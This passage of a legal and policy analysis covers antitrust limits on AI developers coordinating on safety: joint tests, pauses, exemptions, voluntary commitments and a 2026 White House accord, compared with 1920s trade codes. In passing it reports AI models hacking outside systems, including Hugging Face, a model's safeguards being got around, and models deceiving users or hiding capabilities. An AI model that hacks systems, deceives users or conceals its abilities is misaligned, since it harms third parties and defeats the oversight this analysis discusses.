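Developers could also agree to run the same test before releasing a model, for example to see whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason too, because buyers can compare products more easily when every seller measures them the same way. But the companies that write a standard can use it against a competitor.

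In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a maker of plastic pipe for electrical wiring wanted its product approved under the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association published and many state and local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel pipe recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its 1980 meeting, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they were only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally permits. The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld a verdict against the largest of them. The Court accepted that private standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result.

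An AI code written only by the four largest developers would raise the same suspicion. They might require a test that costs $5 million to run, or one that no freely downloadable model could pass. The four would be in a much better position to defend a lawsuit from a small developer if outside scientists had voted on the test, the evidence was public and the small developer had been able to appeal.

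Developers would also need to be careful about enforcement. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas-industry association had unfairly refused to certify its burner as safe, and that gas companies would not supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead without requiring the manufacturer to show harm to the wider public. By analogy, developers could publish test results and let customers decide with fairly little legal risk. But if the companies that rent out computing power agreed to refuse anyone who failed the test, they would risk being sued for organizing a boycott.

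### Delaying or refusing a release

Developers that use a common test can still decide individually whether to release their models. But if they promise one another not to release a model that fails, they have agreed to limit what they sell. Courts normally treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal per se, like price-fixing.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's statement of this rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football on television. The Court weighed the benefits of the limits on broadcasts instead of applying the per se rule, because teams cannot hold a competition without agreeing on some things, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers can sell their products without agreeing on release dates, so they would find it hard to use the same argument.

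Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a good defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers competing on price would do cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without considering whether buildings would become less safe. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

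Developers could still make some safety arguments under the decision. Suppose businesses avoid AI agents because they cannot tell which ones might delete their files. If developers agreed on a minimum standard of reliability, more businesses might buy agents, and the developers could defend the standard as an improvement to the market. The case for a general slowdown, however, is that competition itself makes developers careless, which is close to what the engineers argued. Many of the people a slowdown would protect from, say, an engineered pandemic may also never have bought an AI product. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. That is possible, but the court would have to find a way around the 1978 decision, and a developer's lawyers could hardly count on that.

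### Could developers lawfully agree to pause?

Felstead examines a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pausing AI development after a failed test. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause development of similar models. They would resume once the danger had been investigated and the models met agreed safety thresholds.

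The legal risk depends on how firmly developers commit to pausing. If each developer decides alone whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement for section 1 of the Sherman Act to forbid. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court may treat the contract as automatically illegal. Alternatively, each could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A court might also infer a common plan from the separate contracts. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors who had received the same proposal from a cinema chain, knew that the others had received it too, and went along with it.

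Developers have a reason to want a firm commitment. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Anthropic has argued that stopping alone would only change who was in the lead. It says a credible pause needs several leading developers in several countries, a way to verify that each has stopped, and agreement on what starts and ends the pause. As Felstead points out, the terms that make a pause credible also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

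Four consumers tested part of this argument on September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, when they filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, on behalf of everyone in the country who pays for these companies' AI services. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the consumers argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make a subscription worth less.

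Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs relied on executives' public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treated Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to after *Professional Engineers*.

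The companies have good defenses. Several executives can agree in public that AI is moving too fast without promising one another anything, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar conduct alone is not enough to begin an antitrust case. American law also generally lets competitors lobby the government together, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. The weeks of private work could be more damaging, depending on what the companies discussed. Discussing when to release their next models would put them at much greater legal risk than sharing safety information, such as by comparing security measures.

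By November Amodei was concentrating on legislation and unilateral action, which carry less antitrust risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. A company that acts alone has made no agreement with its rivals. If a statute requires a company to stop work, Felstead expects the antitrust problem largely to disappear.

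### What an official's approval is worth

Informal encouragement from officials gives companies very little protection. The Supreme Court established this in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), a case that grew out of the compulsory codes. In 1935 and 1936, large oil companies in the Midwest propped up gasoline prices by buying small refiners' surplus. The companies argued in their defence that officials who administered the petroleum code had known of such buying and encouraged it. But they had not followed the 1933 Act's procedure for obtaining an exemption. The Court held that "none other would suffice" and upheld their convictions.

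A friendly telephone call or a White House meeting would therefore not give AI developers antitrust immunity, just as Edward Hurley's letter gave the printers none. They would need one of the formal procedures in the table or a new law.

| Form of approval | Who approves | What it covers | Protection against whom | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | The department's Antitrust Division | Proposed conduct described in the request | The Justice Department only, and only as a statement of its present intentions | The department can change its mind at any time |
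| Federal Trade Commission advisory opinion | The commissioners or their staff | Proposed conduct described in the request | The Commission only; staff advice does not bind the commissioners | The Commission can rescind it, but will not punish earlier good-faith reliance on its own advice |
| Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 | Nobody; the organization files a notice | Standard-setting through an open and balanced procedure | Private and state plaintiffs, who can recover only their actual losses from the organization, but not from its members on the same terms | Congress can amend the Act |
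| Defense Production Act voluntary agreement | An official chosen by the President, with a written finding by the Attorney General | Actions within an agreement that helps provide for national defence | Federal, state and private antitrust plaintiffs | Officials can end it early; otherwise it lapses after five years unless renewed |
| New statutory exemption | Congress, or an agency that Congress names | Whatever the statute lists | Whomever the statute names | Repeal, or an expiry date in the statute |

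A business review letter is the easiest of these to obtain. Developers would describe their plan to the Justice Department, which would say whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. The department says it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared this way after full disclosure, so a letter would remove most of the developers' fear of prison. But the department considers only conduct that has not begun, so in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic could have requested a letter only for something beyond the work they were already doing.

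The department can also revise its views. In 2015 it told the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes the Wi-Fi standard, in a letter that it did not intend to challenge the group's new patent policy. In 2020, under different leadership, it wrote that people had wrongly treated the first letter as an endorsement and that parts of the letter's reasoning were out of date.

An advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closer to the provisional approval that Nelson Gaskill proposed in 1922. If the full Commission approves a plan and later rescinds its opinion, it will not proceed against a company that disclosed all the facts, relied on the advice in good faith and stops promptly when told. Unlike the protection Gaskill wanted, this promise binds only the Commission, so the Justice Department, the states and private plaintiffs can still sue. The Commission may also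 rescind an opinion more readily than it once did, because a Supreme Court decision has left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

Private lawsuits could be expensive. Suppose 10 million people subscribe to an AI service, and a jury finds that a year-long unlawful slowdown made each subscription worth $2 a month less. The subscribers' loss would be $240 million, which would be tripled to an award of $720 million. Any one of the companies involved could have to pay the whole sum. Neither a business review letter nor an advisory opinion would reduce it.

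The standards statute would reduce the award to $240 million, plus costs and interest, but only for the organization that wrote the standard. It also guarantees that courts would judge that organization under the rule of reason. Congress deliberately left out the companies that take part in writing the standard, so a neutral body that wrote an AI test would have more protection than the developers on its committee. A related statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, protects companies that do research together and notify the government. It could cover joint work on safety tests, but Felstead notes that it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so a pause would not qualify.

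Under existing law, only the Defense Production Act offers developers a full defence against antitrust claims. The President or a delegate must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence, a term the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Developers would then draft a voluntary agreement at meetings chaired by a government official and attended by representatives of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The Attorney General must also find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. If officials later ended the agreement, anything the developers had already done under it would stay protected. Most of the Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it, but the section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date.

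Officials have used these agreements mainly to secure ships in an emergency, and in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An agreement to share warnings about AI-driven attacks on power stations would fit the Act fairly well. An agreement to delay new models would be harder to justify, because the Act is largely meant to get things produced. It would also need the administration's support. Amodei has warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within months, and an administration that believed this could argue that a delay protects infrastructure.

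### The withdrawn guidelines

Until recently companies could also consult general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which the Justice Department and the Commission issued in 2000. These included what the law firm Pillsbury calls "antitrust safety zones", kinds of cooperation that the agencies would not normally challenge. One zone covered companies with no more than 20 percent of the market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do similar work.

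The two agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that they relied on outdated policies and had not kept up with court decisions. The agencies offered no replacement and encouraged businesses to read the statutes and cases, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the Commission's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

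On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC asked for comments on topics such as joint licensing, pricing by algorithm and data sharing. Several people used the inquiry to ask for protection for AI safety work. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still asking for guidance.

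Restoring the old text would be of limited help. The four companies in the *Buist* case together probably have far more than 20 percent of the market, and if all the leading developers joined a research project, there might not be three independent rivals left. The safety zones also never covered agreements that are automatically illegal. The agencies would help more by explaining in new guidelines when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, as Felstead recommends. But guidelines do not bind the courts, so a private plaintiff could still argue that a pause is automatically illegal.

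### Would an exemption help?

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) argues that the fear of an investigation can deter useful cooperation even when a court would eventually approve it. Rather than a general exemption, it proposes that Congress extend the research statute to limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, under a public procedure with a time limit. Anthropic has also said that it needs clearer antitrust rules to know how it can work with other developers on safety standards.

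The events of September support both sides of this argument. OpenAI had worked with two rivals for weeks without an exemption, so legal uncertainty had not stopped it. But it was sued three days after it confirmed this work, which may make other companies' lawyers more cautious, whatever the court decides.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about a harder case, an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, preferably in prompt business review letters or advisory opinions. One recalled the long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".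 Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and because advocates of other social goals might soon seek the same treatment.

The panel's preference works well for shared warnings and common tests, which are probably lawful already, so a letter from the Justice Department would mostly reassure cautious companies. The approach is poorly suited to a binding pause, because an agency's letter cannot make a pause lawful if the courts would condemn it. Developers would then need protection from Congress or under the Defense Production Act.

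Other critics fear that an exemption would protect the leading companies from competition. On September 15 Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He objected to the combination because regulations could keep new companies out while the exemption let the existing ones stop competing with each other. Given his vote in 2024, he may still be willing to issue guidance.

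Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose ways to organize safety talks in the meantime.

If four leading companies voluntarily slowed down and a fifth did not, the fifth would catch up, so the four might then want a law that binds everybody. The fear that an antitrust exemption would entrench the leaders is therefore strongest when the exemption comes with regulations that newcomers cannot afford to meet. It is much weaker when the exemption covers only warnings about dangerous faults, provided that small developers receive the warnings too.

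The administration seems unlikely to grant broad protection. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and after AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, his administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. It has been less hostile to smaller steps. A senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Developers could respond by asking for a business review of a plan to share warnings or run common tests.

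## How do AI safety codes compare with the codes of the 1920s?

AI developers work under several sets of shared safety rules, but none works quite like a trade practice code. The closest are an agreement within an industry association, a European code linked to a statute, a framework that federal agencies designed for the most capable models, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

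| Arrangement | Who wrote it | Who approved it | What a company gains by following it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, 2025 | The member companies | No public body | Information from other members | No known outside body |
| European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Independent experts, after consultation | The European Commission and a board of member states | A recognized way to show that it obeys the EU's AI Act | The Commission's AI Office |
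| Framework under the US executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, working with developers | The same agencies | Early contact with the government, but no safe harbour | The National Security Agency decides which models count |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The White House and the six companies | The President | No stated legal benefit | Outside evaluators and a committee of each company's board |

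### The Forum and the European code

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The Forum pays for independent safety research and publishes technical reports on how developers can put their safety policies into practice. In March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to share information, but Felstead notes that very few details of how this works are public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members send one another urgent warnings or only general advice.

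The European code came from outside the industry. The European Commission chose independent experts to draft it, and they took comments from about a thousand companies, academics, campaigners and others. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and the Act still applied to it. In that respect the code resembles Group I rules, which described duties that firms already had under a statute.

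### How voluntary is the American framework?

President Trump ordered the American framework on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The framework is narrower than the European code because it covers only models that could help someone break into computer systems. The National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

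The order disclaims any licensing requirement and gives companies no right they could enforce in court. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), by BBB National Programs, an organization that works on industry self-regulation, notes that the order also provides no safe harbour. A developer that cooperates fully gets no protection from lawsuits if its model later causes harm.

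Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Americans lost access too. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials apparently acted on a report from Amazon that someone had got around the model's safeguards. The article calls the decision arbitrary because the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous. The models became available again on July 1.

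On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for permission to release it widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only, because the company had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

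Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without authority from Congress, and expects courts would quickly block any attempt. That is probably right about formal licences, but officials did not need them to delay GPT-5.6. They only needed OpenAI to believe that they might use export controls again, much as radio stations followed Hoover's assignments while they believed he could enforce them.

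The framework therefore has more force behind it than a Group II rule had, but it lacks the hearing and court review that protected a firm accused of breaking a Group I rule. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require judicial review and public disclosure whenever the government restricts an AI model.

### The September accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

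Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and to keep them from hacking other systems. It also agreed to outside evaluation and to progress reviews by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord is closer to the codes of ethics that Hoover's department promoted than to a trade practice code, because the government did not separate the promises that the law supported from those it did not.

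Supporters see this lightness as a strength. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on technology and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Two signers, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were also cautious, each calling the accord a start.

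On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI had noticed the danger, and a new internal control would have helped only if the people running it could overrule the executives. That makes the board committees and outside evaluators the more important part of the accord.

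### The promises of 2023

In 2023 President Biden's administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing safety information and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The companies also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model. Nobody in the government was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

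Wang and colleagues tried to check from public evidence whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, which required 480 scores each. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

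The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple did worst with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The Forum may have helped its members comply, but they were also mostly the largest developers, which had more to publish and more staff.

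The companies averaged 17 percent on protecting weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9 percent, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and, as they report, none of the others got full marks on the three indicators.) These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero. It might have had good reason for this, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. Some of the companies also hardly developed models of their own and had few weights to protect.

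High scores can also be misleading. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. They averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, partly because companies whose models generated neither passed automatically. The eight companies with models that generated sound or pictures averaged 84 percent. The adherence figures for simplified practice had the same weakness.

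Even so, this is better evidence than the 1920s industries' own reports on their codes, because Wang and colleagues set the questions themselves and published a reason for every score. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal, suit each company's business and require companies to publish proof, perhaps in a report after six months. The accord of 2026 partly follows this advice by calling for outside evaluators, but it sets only broad requirements for their assessments.

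### A four-clause code before the Commission of 1929

The table shows how the Commission might have ruled if AI developers had brought a short safety code to a trade practice conference in 1929. The clauses are invented, and the rulings are inferences from how the Commission treated similar rules at the time.

| Invented clause | Likely ruling in 1929 | Closest real rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No developer shall make false claims about the results of its safety tests. | Group I | Bans on false labels |
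| 2. Every developer shall run specified tests before it releases a model. | Group II | The barn-equipment makers' rule on arbitration |
| 3. Developers shall send one another reports of safety incidents. | Group II, without commercial plans | Price reports limited to past sales |
| 4. No developer shall release a model until its rivals agree. | Rejected | The barn-equipment makers' exchange of current price lists |

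The Commission could have enforced only the first clause, because it already treated deceptive claims as unlawful. It still does, and BBB National Programs cites the Commission's recent cases against DoNotPay and Air AI over claims about AI that the companies could not support. The clause would apply to a developer that failed a test and advertised that it had passed, but not to one that ran no tests and said nothing about them. A developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by publishing less.

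No law in 1929 made it unfair competition merely to sell a product without testing it, so the second clause would have gone into Group II and a developer could have ignored it. Combining the two clauses would have given the second some force, because a developer that told customers it followed the code and then skipped the tests would have been deceiving them. The Commission rescinded the cottonseed rule that treated any secret breach as unlawful, but that rule had applied even to a mill that made no public promise.

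The Commission would probably have limited the third clause to facts about past incidents and excluded launch plans. Its remedy for the reinforcing-steel price lists was to publish them to buyers. That suits AI less well, because attackers could exploit a published fault before anyone repaired it. A government office could receive the reports instead. The June 2026 order directed the Treasury to form such a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, with help from the security agencies, but a model's tendency to deceive its users is not a software vulnerability in the usual sense.

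The fourth clause would have let every developer veto its rivals' products. The Commission had refused milder rules, such as the woodworking-machinery makers' limit on trade-in prices. It might have accepted a version in which each developer independently declined to release a model that failed its tests. That version would also have belonged in Group II, and a developer could have changed its mind whenever a rival got ahead.

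These rulings are less certain than they appear in the table, because the Commission was inconsistent about sales below cost and later withdrew some rules it had accepted.

### Two very different industries

BBB National Programs cites history to argue for independent self-regulation of AI. It says some of the most effective systems have combined legal oversight, industry expertise and independent accountability, and gives financial reporting, advertising, privacy and product safety as examples. It promotes this kind of self-regulation, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its examples do not include the codes of the 1920s, so a comparison with those codes has to rest on inference.

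**Number of firms.** The accord has six signers, fewer than the 13 companies at the barn-equipment conference or the 14 in the Sugar Institute. Members of such a small group can agree quickly and watch one another, but they can also collude more easily. Felstead cites a view from RAND, a research organization, that the market for large AI models has features of a natural monopoly, a market that a single firm could supply most cheaply. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build advanced models, and an American code would not bind them. The sugar refiners had the same difficulty when Coca-Cola began to buy abroad.

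AI codes cannot rely as heavily as the Commission did on competitors to report violations. When a jeweller sold a flawed diamond as perfect, the customer overpaid and honest jewellers lost a sale, so both had reason to complain. But an AI model can injure people who have never dealt with its developer. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A rival developer loses no sales in such a case and may even gain some. In this respect, AI codes resemble the headlight standard, which mainly protected people other than the buyer.

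Breaches of AI safety codes can be harder to detect than breaches of the 1920s codes. A standing committee could count the bricks that matched its list. An outsider can test a released model and perhaps expose a false claim about it, but usually cannot see which tests the developer ran before release or how well it guards the weights. Secret rebates were also hard to detect, but the buyer always knew about them. In AI, the nearest equivalent to that buyer is the developer's employee. The *Times* based its story on OpenAI partly on company emails. When Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety research, resigned in 2024, he said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Such accounts are valuable, but they tend to come out after the decision an inspector would have wanted to prevent.

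**The gain from defecting.** Suppose a code requires 30 days of tests, and a new model earns an extra $10 million a day until a rival matches it. A developer that skips the tests gains $300 million. If discovery would cost it $1 billion in fines and lost customers, skipping the tests is profitable on average when the chance of discovery is below 30 percent. The fertilizer company in the earlier example lost its advantage as soon as rivals matched its rebate, but an AI developer may keep the customers it won and spend the revenue from them on its next model.

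Liability reduces this temptation. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and a developer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to test carefully. That reason is weaker if victims cannot trace the harm to the developer's model, or if the damage would far exceed what the developer could pay.

Sharing incident reports creates a smaller temptation. A developer could read its rivals' reports but withhold its own, to avoid embarrassment and keep information from them. An association could exclude a member that did this if it could tell a developer hiding incidents from one that had none to report.

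**Expertise in government.** The Bureau of Standards, which ran simplified practice, became the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 1988. The institute is still part of the Commerce Department and now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. In May 2026 the department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

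People disagree about whether the government knows enough to judge a safety code. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the government has resources no private firm can match, including classified intelligence and expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against biological and nuclear weapons. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that the Trump administration had not hired the experts it needed and was approving models through an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Both could be right, because an official who knows a great deal about nerve agents may still not know how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

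Expertise and legal powers are also split between agencies, as they were in the 1920s, when the Bureau of Standards had the laboratories and the Federal Trade Commission had the power to act against false labels. Under the June order, officials only have to consult the standards institute, while the National Security Agency decides which models count. Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against false claims.

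Small AI developers are absent from the federal framework's development, much as farmers were from that of the creameries' code. On August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House to discuss the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the resulting rules private and that smaller developers were unhappy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that on October 13 the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered or who had access to it. Several senators have written to the administration to ask what it contains.

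Customers and the people whom an AI accident might injure have even less say in the discussion than the small developers. The accord came out of a meeting between the President and technology executives. The European code shows that a wider group can take part in drafting, as highway engineers did on a small scale for paving bricks. The present framework is less public than even the trade practice conferences were. The Commission printed the rules it approved, so people who had no say in a code could at least read it and object.
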